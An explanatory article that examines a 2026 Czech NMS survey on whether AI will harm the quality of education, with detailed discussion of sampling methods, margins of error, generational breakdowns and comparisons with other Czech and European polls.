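# The 2026 Czech survey on artificial intelligence and the quality of education

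## What the survey asked and what people answered

In late August and early September 2026, the Czech research agency NMS surveyed about a thousand adults on artificial intelligence (AI) in schools. Thirty per cent expected AI to improve the quality of education, while nearly half expected it to have a negative effect. Still, 61% said that schools should teach pupils to work with AI. Only 13% wanted AI to take over marking tests from teachers. The Czech press made the figures public in November 2026. The fullest account is Markéta Plíhalová's article *Polovina Čechů se bojí, že umělá inteligence sníží kvalitu vzdělávání* ("Half of Czechs fear that artificial intelligence will lower the quality of education"), published in the weekly Respekt on 9 November.

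### The technology, the agency and the schools

The current argument about AI in schools is mostly about generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or Gemini that produces text, images or code. A user types an instruction in ordinary language, and the program composes an answer piece by piece, following patterns learned from a very large body of existing text. People can reasonably disagree about its effect on learning because the same program can explain a quadratic equation to a pupil or do the pupil's homework.

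Besides chatbots, AI includes translation programs, speech recognition and exercise software that picks the next task to suit the pupil. As Respekt reports them, the questions refer simply to "AI", so respondents could have had any of these in mind, though they probably thought of chatbots. Most had probably tried AI themselves. MediaGuru's *Češi zapojují AI do nakupování, u mladých je to většina* covers another NMS survey, in which almost three quarters of Czechs had done so.

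NMS Market Research is a mid-sized private company in Prague. Sociologists and IT specialists founded it as Network Media Service, according to a history of the trade by SIMAR, the association of Czech research agencies. Research World dates its work from 1999. SIMAR's yearly market report, *Výroční zpráva o stavu výzkumného trhu 2024* (2025), ranks NMS sixth in the country by turnover, with 100 to 120 million crowns, behind five international firms. NMS has polled Czechs about AI before, sometimes for a client. Novinky's *Umělé inteligenci v bankovnictví nevěří třetina Čechů* reports a 2026 survey of 1,000 people for Raiffeisenbank, in which 34% distrusted AI in banking. Respekt names no client for the survey on education.

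Czech children start in basic school, which has nine grades and usually runs from age six to fifteen. Grades 1 to 5 form the first stage and grades 6 to 9 the second. Some pupils leave early for a multi-year gymnasium, an academic school whose lower years run alongside the second stage. The rest choose after the ninth grade between an ordinary gymnasium, a vocational secondary school that ends in the *maturita* (the school-leaving examination), and a trade school that does not. Ipsos' *Rodiče a učivo* (2025), a separate survey of 1,000 parents, gives a rough idea of the proportions: 69% answered about a child in basic school, 10% about one in a gymnasium of either kind, 17% about one in a vocational school with *maturita* and 4% about one in a trade school. Each school writes its own teaching programme from a framework curriculum (RVP in Czech) issued by the education ministry. These frameworks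 already cover digital skills, according to the legal guide *Umělá inteligence a právo ve škole* (2024).

### How NMS collected the answers

NMS ran the survey online in the days around the start of the Czech school year. Respekt describes the sample as representative of the adult population, meaning that it was chosen or adjusted so that its answers could stand for those of all adults. How NMS did this is unknown. For *Česká společnost očima generace nedůvěry* (2020), a joint project with the Forum 2000 Foundation, NMS selected 2,005 people aged 15 to 35 by sex, age, education and place of residence, and it quite likely did something similar in 2026. With a thousand respondents, chance alone can shift a figure for the whole sample by about three percentage points either way, and a figure for one generation by more.

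Online surveys are common in Czech market research. According to SIMAR, online questionnaires made up 38% of the market's turnover in 2024, up from 2% in 2005, while face-to-face interviewing fell from 42% to 7%. Agencies usually find online respondents through a panel, a pool of people who have agreed in advance to fill in questionnaires. One panel firm that works to SIMAR's standards and is listed in Quirk's *Directory of Top Market Research and Insight Solution Providers* checks every new member's identity by text message and has recruited about 30% of its members offline. Respekt does not name the panel that NMS used.

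The survey covered only adults, so it left out every pupil in basic school and most pupils in secondary school. These are the people who would take the AI lessons.

NMS does not appear to have published a release, a questionnaire or tables for this survey. The public information comes from newspaper reports, which omit the exact wording and order of the questions, the answers on offer and the precise number of respondents. The order could have affected the results, because someone who had just told a pollster that AI will damage education might feel some pull to be consistent if the next question was about putting it into lessons.

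### Quality, teaching and marking

On the quality of education, 30% expected a positive effect and nearly half expected a negative one. The remaining people, about a fifth, may have expected no change, expected good and bad effects in equal measure, or not known. Respekt does not report these answers separately.

"Quality of education" is a loose phrase. When CVVM, the public opinion centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences, asked in 2025 what the education system ought to develop, people put responsibility, independence and moral values first. They thought it was best at developing the ability to work with information, along with vocational skills and general knowledge. A respondent thinking of independence might see a chatbot as a threat, while one thinking of work with information might see it as a help. Respondents to the same CVVM survey also rated types of school very differently, with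 gymnasiums and universities highest and trade schools lowest. The NMS question, as Respekt reports it, was about education in general, and the report gives no period over which respondents were to imagine the effect.

Czechs were already thinking about the quality of education when NMS surveyed them. Týden.cz's *Méně experimentů, více kvality* (2026) reports an August survey of 505 people by the agency STEM/MARK, in which nearly two thirds wanted the government to focus on the quality of teaching and what children really learn. Only 6% wanted it to focus on abolishing the ninth grade, which politicians were then debating. So NMS was asking about AI's effect on what people cared about most in schools, which may have made some of them warier than a question about, say, teachers' paperwork, though this is a guess.

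The second question was whether schools should teach pupils to work with AI. 61% answered "definitely yes" or "rather yes" (*spíše ano* in Czech), and the other 39% said no or gave no opinion. Because "rather yes" is only a leaning, the mandate would be stronger if most of the 61% had chosen "definitely yes", but the published figure doesn't show how they split. "Working with AI" could also mean anything from one lesson on checking a chatbot's answers to daily use in every subject, and it could start in the first grade or the ninth. The result shows majority support for the aim, but not necessarily for any particular plan.

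Plíhalová sums up the first two results as one attitude: AI bodes ill, but children have to learn to use it anyway. If "nearly half" means 48%, then 52% did not expect harm. Even if all of them wanted schools to teach AI, the rest of the 61% who wanted it, 9% of the sample, must have expected harm. The share who held both views could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 48%. At the low end, most respondents would have either expected no harm and wanted AI taught or expected harm and not wanted it taught, and few would have held the resigned view that Plíhalová describes. A table crossing the two questions would show the actual share.

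In the third question, NMS asked whether AI should take over the marking of *písemky* from teachers, and 13% were in favour. *Písemky* are written tests that Czech teachers set and mark for their own classes. Because the question asked about AI taking over, a respondent who would like a program to suggest marks and leave the decision to the teacher could still have answered no.

Since 61% of respondents wanted schools to teach AI and only 13% wanted AI to mark students' work, at least 48% wanted the teaching but did not favour the marking. Even if all of the 13% were among the 30% who expected AI to improve education, more than half of those optimists did not support machine marking.

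### Differences between generations

Respekt reports no marked differences between men and women or between generations, except that millennials were more optimistic than others about AI's effect on the quality of education. It does not say by how much. On the teaching question, it reports that 67% of millennials wanted schools to teach pupils to work with AI, and that 36% of Generation Z, the youngest respondents, would keep AI out of lessons.

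Respekt gives no birth years for these labels, and Czech researchers do not all define them the same way. *Generace X a Y očima dat* (Peňázová and Šoltés, 2023) counts people born from 1981 to 1996 as millennials. By that definition, millennials were roughly 30 to 45 when NMS surveyed them. Generation Z then starts with 1997, and its members in the sample were about 18 to 29, since NMS surveyed only adults. NMS Market Research's earlier study of attitudes to climate change, *Globální výzvy očima Generace Z* (2024), fits this boundary, as it defined Generation Z as people aged 15 to 26. Ipsos' *Generace XYZ (opět) v krizi* (2022) counts people born from 1980 to 1994 as millennials, which puts those born in 1995 and 1996 in Generation Z. A shift of two years would probably not change the percentages much, but it is a reason not to compare the NMS generations directly with another agency's.

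The published figures for millennials and Generation Z measure opposite answers, so they don't by themselves show that millennials are more enthusiastic than younger people. If 36% of Generation Z said no, up to 64% may have said yes, slightly more than the 61% for the whole sample. If many young respondents were undecided, the share saying yes was lower. The figures also don't establish that Generation Z is more critical than the rest. Testing this requires the share of all respondents who said no, and the reports show only that this was at most 39%, the figure if nobody was undecided. NMS presumably has the full breakdown and may be right to call the youngest group more critical.

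The millennials' 67% is 6 percentage points above the overall figure, which includes the millennials themselves. If they make up about a quarter of Czech adults, the average for everyone else is about 59%.

Lucie Režná of NMS offered Respekt some explanations, which Respekt presents as possible reasons. They are conjectures by someone who knows the data, not findings of the survey. Režná pointed out that millennials are of working age, that they often use AI in their jobs and that many now have children at school. They may therefore see lessons in AI as preparation for the labour market their children will enter. This is a sensible account of why a parent would want the lessons. It explains less well the one difference that Respekt singles out, the millennials' greater optimism about the quality of education, because a parent can want a child to master AI and still expect schools to get worse.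 People in their late forties and early fifties also work and have children at school, so if Režná is right, some of the same enthusiasm should turn up among them. Comparing parents with childless people of the same age would test this fairly directly, provided that NMS asked about children.

Režná made two suggestions about Generation Z. One was that young people believe they can learn what they need on their own, without school. They do seem at ease with AI tools, since a majority of them use AI when they shop, according to the headline of the MediaGuru report. But people who are at ease with AI may also want lessons in it, so this is only weak evidence for the suggestion.

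Režná also suggested that schools themselves create the negative attitude, because they still tend to disapprove of AI or ban it outright. It is unclear whether most schools do so. Hospodářské noviny's *Zpátky do školy* (2026), a newspaper supplement on education, describes teachers who often have no school rules on the subject. Most Czechs aged 23 or older in the summer of 2026 had also finished secondary school by the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they never experienced a school's attitude to chatbots, except perhaps at university. Those ages make up more than half of the range that Generation Z covers in this survey. If Režná's explanation is right, opposition should be concentrated among respondents aged 18 to 22, but a sample of a thousand includes so few of them that the survey could hardly show it.

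### How the newspapers put it

Novinky's *Češi se bojí vlivu AI na kvalitu vzdělávání* ("Czechs fear AI's influence on the quality of education") was online by 3 November, before Respekt reported the survey. Both headlines use the Czech verb *bát se*, "to be afraid".

The headlines describe fear, but respondents reported an expectation that AI's effect on quality would be negative. A pensioner with no grandchildren may expect schools to get somewhat worse without worrying about it, and a parent may expect improvement on balance and still be afraid for one particular child. To measure fear, NMS would have had to ask how worried people were, and neither report mentions such a question. Expectation and fear surely overlap a great deal, so the headlines are not far wrong. Respekt's headline also rounds the article's "nearly half" up to "half", probably a difference of a point or two.

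Novinky writes that Czechs reject the idea of AI easing teachers' work by marking tests, but the only known figure is the 13% in favour. The remaining 87% includes both opponents and anyone undecided, and no report separates the two. Novinky's reading would be wrong only if a very large number of people were undecided. Wanting schools to teach AI, at 61%, was the only published answer given by a majority of the whole sample. Neither headline mentioned it, though Respekt included it in the line below.

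## How exact the percentages are

NMS used answers from people who fill in questionnaires online to estimate percentages for more than eight million Czech adults. Agencies usually do this by recruiting a panel, inviting some of its members, filling quotas and weighting the answers. Other Czech agencies have described how they take these steps, and NMS probably worked similarly.

### From a panel to a percentage

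NMS used to have its own online panel. According to Greenbook, a directory of research companies, that panel merged with those of Nielsen Admosphere and STEM/MARK to form the company now called National Sample. NMS may still find its respondents there. Members earn rewards, which they can cash in once they reach 8 euros. They can take part in up to 45 surveys a year and complete 15 on average, according to National Sample's *Why work with us*.

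People who join such a panel are at ease online, and people who rarely use the internet mostly stay out. This matters more in a survey about AI than in surveys on some other subjects, because whatever keeps people offline probably also affects their view of the technology. The Czech Statistical Office's *ICT in households and ICT users* (2025) puts internet users at 88% of people over 16, so an online survey cannot reach the other 12%. Most of them are probably old, since only six in ten elderly households had a connection. Many more people read email and pay bills online but would never sign up to answer questionnaires.

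The resulting error equals the share of people missing multiplied by the difference between their answers and everyone else's. Nobody has asked offline Czechs the NMS questions, but the CVVM survey can serve as a substitute. In Katrňáková and Marek (2026), *Umělá inteligence (AI)*, 74% of people who use AI at least weekly wanted the country to support its development, against 49% of those who use it less or never. If offline people differed from the rest by the same 25 percentage points on AI lessons, leaving them out would inflate the result by 0.12 × 25 = 3 points, and the true figure would be 58% instead of 61%. The same two groups differed by only 6 points on whether using AI weakens people's thinking, which would produce an error of less than one point.

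If none of the missing 12% wanted schools to teach AI, support among all adults would still be 54%. Taking "nearly half" as 49%, the share of all adults who expect harm to the quality of education could be anywhere from 43% to 55%, so whether pessimists are a majority could depend on the missing people's views. They probably lean towards pessimism, so Czech adults may be a little more pessimistic than the survey suggests.

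The agency invites some of its panel members, and the places go to those who respond quickly. In a document from the Czech state's register of contracts, STEM/MARK says it monitors completed questionnaires and adjusts whom it invites, and how insistently it reminds them, until it has enough respondents from each group. An invitation that mentions AI would attract people with strong views on it. An agency can avoid this by keeping the topic vague, but the wording of the NMS invitation is unknown.

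In a quota sample, the agency fills set shares, or quotas, for each sex, age group, education level and region. In an example with 1,500 interviews from Charles University's teaching slides, *Kvótní výběr*, Prague has 11.9% of the population and gets 178 interviews, while South Bohemia has 6.1% and gets 92. The researcher then divides each region's interviews by sex, age and education. Ipsos' *Ve stínu ChatGPT* (2024), which surveyed 1,232 people about AI and the media, used the same four traits and the size of the municipality.

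Quotas make a sample resemble the country on the traits they cover, but they can't make the people within each group typical of it. For example, 31% of the members of another Czech panel, described in SC&C's *PANEL BOOK 2025*, are 65 or over. SC&C can easily fill a quota of pensioners, but only with pensioners who answer questionnaires online. Only 4% of members are aged 18 to 29, far below their share of the adult population, so a quota of young people has to come from a small pool.

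Finally, the agency weights the answers to correct any remaining imbalance. It divides a group's share of the population by its share of the sample, and counts each member of the group as that many people. If people with a trade certificate were 30% of adults but only 24% of respondents, each would count as 1.25 people. Weighting works only for traits that the agency has asked about and whose national totals it knows. It also relies on people describing themselves correctly, and according to *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024), commercial online surveys contain many inaccurate answers.

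Weighting cannot add people whom the agency never reached, so some Czech surveys mix methods. In Česká televize's *Trendy Česka* (2025), a survey of 1,200 voters, the agency Kantar conducted about 70% of the interviews by calling randomly generated telephone numbers and the rest through an online panel with quotas.

### How CVVM draws its sample

CVVM uses a probability sample, in which a random draw gives each person a known chance of selection. Until the end of 2024, its interviewers filled quotas face to face. It then switched to a panel that people cannot sign up for, as Pilnáček and Čadová explain in *Změna metodologie výzkumů CVVM*.

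CVVM starts from a state register of buildings. It divides the country into 66 strata by region and size of municipality. Within each stratum it draws municipalities, giving larger ones a better chance, and within each municipality it draws six buildings, again favouring those with more residents. It then draws one household in each building and one person in each household. Once a household is drawn, somebody who lives alone is certain to be picked, while a member of a household of four has one chance in four, so CVVM gives the person from the larger household a larger weight. Its interviewers visit the addresses and ask the chosen people to join. Most then answer online, and those who don't use the internet answer in person.

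This reaches people who would never have volunteered, but it doesn't fully make up for the missing 12%. Of the 1,031 respondents to the CVVM survey on AI, 1,008 answered online and 23, or about 2%, face to face. CVVM's weights go no higher than 3, so those 23 could count for at most 69 people, or about 7% of the sample, which means offline Czechs are probably still underrepresented.

A random draw also determines only whom the agency asks, and many people refuse. Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026), in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, cite an analysis of 23 such panels around the world, which on average recruited fewer than a fifth of the people they sought. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) notes that random sampling is expensive compared with non-probability sampling.

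### How far online samples miss

There is no official count of opinions to check a survey against, so researchers test samples on facts. In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau (2023) gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 American adults each. Three came from probability panels. The other three were opt-in samples of people who had volunteered online, with quotas for age and sex, ethnicity and education. Mercer and Lau weighted all six in the same way, including for how often people used the internet, and compared the results with 28 official statistics on matters such as smoking, employment and state benefits.

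The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the probability panels by 2.6. With 5,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely shift a percentage by more than about 1.4 points, or slightly more after weighting. Most of the opt-in samples' error must therefore have come from who answered and how truthfully they did, so a larger sample would not have removed it.

The opt-in samples missed by 11.2 points for people aged 18 to 29, but by only 2.6 points for those aged 65 and over. Mercer and Lau put much of this down to "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully. In the opt-in samples, 8% of all respondents and 15% of the supposed 18- to 29-year-olds answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with about 1% in the probability panels. Someone who only wants the reward may say yes to everything in case a no ends the questionnaire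 early. Many of the supposed young people who did this probably weren't young, as recent birth years were at the top of the list.

Respondents like these would distort a small percentage much more than a large one. Suppose that 8% of the NMS respondents had said yes regardless of the question. Among the other respondents, support for machine marking would be about 5% instead of 13%, since (13 − 8) / 92 is 0.054, while support for AI lessons would fall only from 61% to 58%.

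A Czech panel may do better than this. National Sample uses a camera to check members' sex and age, scores the quality of their answers and expels those who repeatedly make errors. The teaching question also offered degrees of agreement instead of just yes or no. It is hard to know how much these things help without a Czech test like the American one. The 5.8 points are therefore a rough guide to the error that can remain after quotas and weighting, and the NMS figures could be more or less accurate.

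Probability panels also have errors. Ivanovska and colleagues pooled 1,897 comparisons from 44 studies and found an average relative bias of 23%, equivalent to reporting 37% when the true figure is 30%. A few very large errors raised that average, and the median was 12%. All three probability panels that Mercer and Lau studied overestimated turnout in the 2020 US presidential election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because people who agree to join a panel are also more likely to vote. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point. CVVM's design deserves more trust than an opt-in panel, but a difference between CVVM and NMS results doesn't prove that NMS was wrong.

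### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a survey percentage that chance in sampling alone would usually produce. Suppose that a share *p* of all adults would answer yes, and that an agency draws *n* of them at random. If it repeated the draw many times, the results would scatter around *p* with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), and about 95% of them would lie within 1.96 standard deviations. The margin is therefore

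1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n).

For the 61% who wanted schools to teach AI, with *n* = 1,000, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 1,000) = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points. The margin is widest at 50% and narrows towards 0% and 100%.

| Answer | Share | Margin (points) | Range | Margin with an effective sample of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools should teach AI | 61% | 3.0 | 58–64% | 3.4 |
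| AI will harm quality | 49% | 3.1 | 46–52% | 3.5 |
| AI will improve quality | 30% | 2.8 | 27–33% | 3.2 |
| AI should mark tests | 13% | 2.1 | 11–15% | 2.3 |

The last column allows for weighting. When some respondents count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on a few people, so chance affects it more. A standard approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish accounts for this with an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 200 respondents have a weight of 2 and 800 have a weight of 0.75, the weights still add up to 1,000, but the effective size is 1,000² / 1,250 = 800. The NMS weights are unknown, so this effective size is only an example.

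The margin-of-error formula strictly holds only for random samples. It describes how results would vary if the sample were drawn repeatedly with known chances of selection, which Ivanovska and colleagues note are required for valid statistical inference. A volunteer panel has no such draw. People still quote the margin for quota samples, and it is reasonable to read it as a rough minimum, because the make-up of the panel adds an unknown error.

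The main results would hold even with quite a lot of such error. NMS would have to be off by more than 11 points, about twice the average error in American surveys, for the 61% majority to really be a minority. Pessimists also clearly outnumbered optimists, by 49% to 30%. That gap is 19 points, and the margin of error for a gap between two answers to the same question is about 5.4 points here. But the survey can't show whether pessimists are more or less than half of the country, because 50% is within the margin of error even before counting other errors.

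### Do millennials and Generation Z differ from the rest?

Results for one generation come from far fewer people. Respekt reports that 67% of millennials wanted AI lessons, but does not say how many millennials were surveyed. If there were 280, about 188 of them wanted the lessons, which leaves about 422 of the sample's 610 supporters among the other 720 respondents. Support among those 720 would then be 58.7%, which is 8.3 points lower than among millennials.

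The margin of error for a gap between two separate groups is 1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂), which is 6.6 points here. The real gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 points. If millennials and everyone else agreed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 1.3% of the time. That is below 5%, the conventional threshold for calling a result statistically significant.

They pass more narrowly after weighting. If the weights have the same effect as in the example above, the margin grows to 7.4 points and the probability doubles to 2.6%. The published percentages are also rounded, so the unweighted probability could be anywhere between about 0.4% and 4%, depending on the exact values behind the 67% and the 61%.

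A bigger problem is that somebody looked at several generations and reported the one that stood out. With enough groups, one will usually stand out by luck. If NMS compared each of four generations with everyone else, a cautious rule called the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by four, so the probability must be below 1.25%. The unweighted result is just above this limit and the weighted one is clearly above it. If NMS compared all four generations on all three questions, the limit for those twelve comparisons drops to about 0.4%. The correction is strict, and a real difference can easily fail it in a sample of this size. Millennials may well be keener on AI lessons than other people, but the evidence is weak. Their greater optimism about the quality of education can't be tested without a published percentage.

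Generation Z is an even smaller group, with roughly 150 people aged 18 to 29 if the sample matched the population's age distribution. The margin of error on the 36% of them who would keep AI out of lessons is then 7.7 points, or a range of 28% to 44%. With the same weighting as before, the margin is 8.6 points. The American opt-in samples were also least accurate for this age group.

Generation Z would count as more critical than the other 850 respondents, by the usual 5% standard, only if about 28% or fewer of those others were opponents. Opponents would then make up about 29% of the whole sample. Since 61% were in favour, the remaining 10% would have to have been undecided, which is quite possible.

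### How many people hold both views

Plíhalová's summary in Respekt, that AI bodes ill but children must learn it anyway, describes only the people who gave both answers. If "nearly half" means that 49% were pessimistic, and 61% wanted AI lessons, then between 10% (49 + 61 − 100) and 49% of the sample gave both answers. That is between about a fifth of the pessimists and all of them.

Even the lower limit depends on the two percentages being right. If each was 5 points too high, the true figures would be 44% and 56%, which add up to 100%, and there might be no overlap. A 5-point error is larger than the margins in the table but within the average error of the American opt-in samples.

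If the two opinions were unrelated, 61% of the pessimists would want lessons, the same share as everyone else, and the overlap would be 0.49 × 0.61, or 30% of the sample. Most pessimists would then fit Plíhalová's description. But people who expect AI to improve education are presumably keener on teaching it, so support among the pessimists was probably below 61%. For it to fall under half, support among everyone else would have to be above 72%. This is plausible. If nine in ten of the optimists and just under half of the people who expected neither benefit nor harm wanted AI lessons, the pessimists would be split evenly.

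## What other surveys find when they ask differently

About five months before the NMS survey, 81% of respondents to the CVVM survey agreed that using AI makes people worse at thinking and making decisions. In the NMS survey, "nearly half" expected AI to harm the quality of education. Both figures can be right, and most of the difference is probably because the two surveys used different questions.

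### How 81% and "nearly half" fit together

CVVM told respondents that "AI" meant generative AI such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, then asked them to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a four-point scale. According to Katrňáková and Marek, 35% definitely agreed with the statement about thinking, 46% rather agreed, 14% disagreed and 5% did not know. People who used AI at least weekly agreed almost as often as everyone else, at 79% against 85%.

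Of those weekly users, 79% also agreed that AI would make everyday life easier, so at least 58% (79 + 79 − 100) must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, just as a driver may know that satellite navigation has weakened her sense of direction and still be glad to have it.

The statement about thinking describes one bad effect, and people can agree with it without deciding whether AI's good effects are larger. NMS asked for something closer to an overall judgment. CVVM also asked for an overall judgment in the same survey as the statement about thinking, but about people's own lives. CVVM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that 24% expected AI to affect their lives positively in the coming years, 22% negatively, and 43% gave a neutral answer. So at least 59% of respondents (81 − 22) agreed that AI makes people worse at thinking but didn't expect it to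 be bad for them personally. Some of them were presumably thinking of other people when they agreed. The gap between 81% and "nearly half" is modest compared with this 59-point gap within one survey.

The NMS question was also about schools. Someone who thinks chatbots weaken the mind may trust teachers to control their use, or may be thinking of office workers. Another respondent may expect the quality of education to fall because cheating will make marks worthless, without having any view on how AI affects thinking.

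Acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, may also have affected the results. At most 21% of CVVM's respondents can have agreed with everything, because only 21% agreed that AI is overrated and will not have much influence. Even if all of them did, 60 of the other 79 respondents in every hundred, or 76%, still agreed that AI harms thinking. A milder form of acquiescence is harder to rule out. For someone with no firm opinion, "rather agree" takes less effort than working out an objection, and it was the most common answer here. CVVM could have measured this effect by asking half of the sample whether they agreed that AI makes people better at thinking, then comparing the two halves.

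An open question avoids the problem because it gives people nothing to agree with. CVVM asked everyone who had heard of AI, which was 99% of the sample, to name its benefits and risks for humanity in their own words. The risk they mentioned most often was weaker critical thinking, laziness or dependence on AI (30%), followed by disinformation (23%), loss of control over AI (17%) and loss of jobs (16%). The numbering of the questions suggests that respondents wrote these answers before they saw the twelve statements. The 30% is close to the 35% who later definitely agreed, and these people probably hold the belief most firmly. Many of the others may have accepted the idea only once CVVM suggested it.

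Only 7% named education, studying or learning among the benefits, compared with 24% who named help with work and routine tasks. The other 93% may still see some benefit for learning, since people write down what comes to mind first. Another 22% mentioned access to information, which a pupil might well count as learning. Still, without prompting, Czechs mentioned damage to the mind about four times as often as help with education.

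How a pollster groups the answers also matters. From the same survey, a newspaper could truthfully report that nearly nine in ten Czechs are concerned about AI or that three in four are enthusiastic about it. The first figure counts the 87% who felt at least some concern about the development of AI, although only 43% felt significant or enormous concern. The second counts the 74% who felt at least a little enthusiasm. CVVM instead groups people with little enthusiasm with those who had none, and reports a combined 75%.

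Two other statements are relevant to NMS's finding that 61% wanted schools to teach AI. In the CVVM survey, 52% agreed that people who do not learn to control AI will have serious problems, while 36% disagreed. This belief, which is behind Plíhalová's "children have to learn it anyway", is fairly common, but only 10% definitely agreed. If Czech opinion was the same in both surveys, at least 9% of adults wanted AI lessons for some other reason. The share who agreed that the Czech Republic should support the development of AI was also 61%, which matches the NMS figure by coincidence. That support could mean funding research or companies, and someone could favour it and still want chatbots kept out of the classroom.

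### What "quality of education" may mean

As far as the press reports show, NMS left respondents to decide what "quality of education" meant, and it could mean how good schools are in general. *Hodnocení kvality vzdělání, možnosti dosažení vzdělání a priorit rozvoje* (Marek, 2025) reports a CVVM survey on this question, which 1,640 people aged 15 and over answered in August 2025. Across all types of school, an average of 67% rated the level of education as very or rather good, with 73% for gymnasiums, 66% for basic schools and 58% for trade schools. Only 27% thought that basic schools were bad. Even if all of these people were among the pessimists in the NMS survey, more than two fifths of the pessimists would not have rated basic schools as bad. Many respondents must therefore have expected a decline from a level they found acceptable.

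"Quality of education" could also mean what children take away from school. CVVM listed twelve things that education might develop and asked how important each was and how well Czech schools developed it. Here are the ones AI seems most likely to affect, for better or worse.

| What schools might develop | Very important | Schools do it well |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of responsibility | 78% | 36% |
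| Independence | 72% | 49% |
| Working with information | 68% | 66% |
| Forming one's own opinion | 68% | 51% |
| General knowledge | 54% | 54% |
| Creativity | 44% | 51% |

Schools get the lowest scores in the table for responsibility and independence, and pupils practise neither when they hand in an essay written by a chatbot. On responsibility, 56% said that schools do badly. On independence, 49% said that schools do well and 44% that they do badly. People already think that schools are good at teaching pupils to work with information, so they may see less to gain from AI there.

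Which meaning comes to mind probably depends on who is answering. Among university graduates, 82% called working with information very important, compared with 63% of the least educated group. Only 41% of graduates said the same of discipline, compared with 63% of the least educated. Marek also calculated how closely the ratings went together, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The weakest connection, at 0.13, was between discipline and working with information, so whether somebody values one barely predicts whether they value the other. These are differences of emphasis, as at least 89% called each of the twelve aims very or fairly important. But people with different levels of education may have had different aims in mind when they answered NMS.

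The STEM/MARK survey of August 2026 may explain how people could be pessimistic about quality and still want AI lessons. Nearly two thirds wanted the government to focus on quality, and Týden.cz reports that two fifths wanted it to modernise what schools teach. Respondents could treat these as separate matters, seeing AI lessons as a modern subject that schools ought to add and judging quality by whether children can still read a long text and do fractions.

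### How many Czech adults use AI

Estimates of AI use in the Czech Republic in 2026 range from 56% to 78%. The Czech Statistical Office found that 56% of people aged 16 and over used AI applications in the first half of the year, according to Prague Daily News' *More Than Half of Czech Republic's Population Uses AI* (2026). In the CVVM survey, 72% used AI tools at least sometimes. *TMT Highlights Czech Republic 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Deloitte, reports that 78% use AI at least occasionally.

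Some of this gap depends on what counts as use. CVVM's 72% includes 21% who used AI less than once a week. Without them, the figure is 51%, which is below the Statistical Office's. Only 21% used AI every day, and 27% never used it.

The result also depends on who is in the sample. The Czech research institute STEM surveyed 1,315 people online in late April 2026. Of these, 59% used AI regularly or occasionally and another 12% had at least tried it. alphai.cz's *Three quarters of the Czech Internet already use AI* (2026) notes that these figures cover only internet users. They make up 89% of the population over 16, so the 59% corresponds to about 53% of that whole age group, close to the official figure. The difference is largest among older people. STEM put regular or occasional use at 35% among internet users aged 60 and over, whereas the Statistical Office counted 17% of all people over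 65.

Finally, figures go out of date quickly. The share among people aged 16 and over rose from 32% in 2025 to 56% within a year. *Statistika a umělá inteligence* (2026), in the May issue of the Statistical Office's own magazine, Statistika a my, gave 35%. This must be the 2025 result, and it is slightly higher than 32% because it leaves out everyone over 74.

Roughly half of Czech adults use AI fairly regularly, and around two thirds have at least tried it. The share was probably higher among the NMS respondents, who all answered online.

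### Czechs and other Europeans

No pollster seems to have asked the NMS question on quality in another country. On the most similar questions, Czechs are slightly less positive about AI than most of their neighbours, but not unusually so.

The best comparison is a study for CEDMO, a research centre on digital media led by Charles University. Between 17 November and 8 December 2025, Ipsos surveyed 16,422 people aged 15 and over in nine countries, using online panels and quotas. It asked them to say, on a seven-point scale, whether the use of AI in everyday life gave them positive or negative expectations overall. The three points at one end counted as positive and the three at the other as negative.

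| Country | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| Estonia | 47% | 33% | 21% |
| Hungary | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Poland | 41% | 33% | 27% |
| Slovakia | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| Germany | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| Czechia | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| Finland | 34% | 27% | 39% |
| France | 33% | 33% | 34% |

Czechia ranks seventh of the nine countries, though it is within three points of the averages of 41% positive and 28% negative. Each country had about 1,740 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points for the gap between Czechs and Slovaks, so the 2-point gap in positive answers could easily be chance. The 4-point gap in negative answers is probably real but small. Both countries differ more from Estonia, where 62% found AI exciting, compared with 30% in each of them.

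The figures in the Czech row may also depend on how the question was worded. A few months later, CVVM found that only 24% of Czechs were positive and 22% negative about AI's effect on their own lives. CVVM's neutral answer probably attracted people who would have chosen a point next to the middle of a seven-point scale, since Czechs are unlikely to have lost interest over one winter.

Slovaks may use AI slightly more than Czechs. STVR's *78 percent of Slovak Population Using AI Tools in 2026* (2026) reports that 78% of 1,003 people surveyed in February used AI and 26% used it daily, compared with 72% and 21% in the CVVM survey. For *AI ako príležitosť aj hrozba* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 1,009 Slovak adults online in May. About 80% had used AI, 55% were amazed by what it can do, and 45% considered it potentially dangerous. Ipsos published no Slovak results about schools.

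Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion poll, has asked EU citizens, including Czechs, about AI in education. The May 2025 survey reached nearly 25,800 people, according to Agence Europe's *Despite fears related to inequalities and AI use* (2025). The questionnaire, printed in the European Commission's *Future needs in digital education* (2025), offered three positions: AI can improve teaching and educators should not be afraid to experiment; AI can bring both benefits and risks, and educators should explore both; or AI "does not belong in the classroom".

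Euronews (2026) reports that more than half of EU respondents chose the mixed answer, "benefits and risks". Outright rejection was most common in France, at 28%, and Ireland, at 27%, so the Czech figure cannot have been higher than 27%. That is far below the nearly half who expected harm in the NMS survey a year later. Opinion may have become more negative in the meantime, but people who expect some harm can also choose "benefits and risks", which is a comfortable answer. NMS would probably have counted fewer pessimists if it had offered that option.

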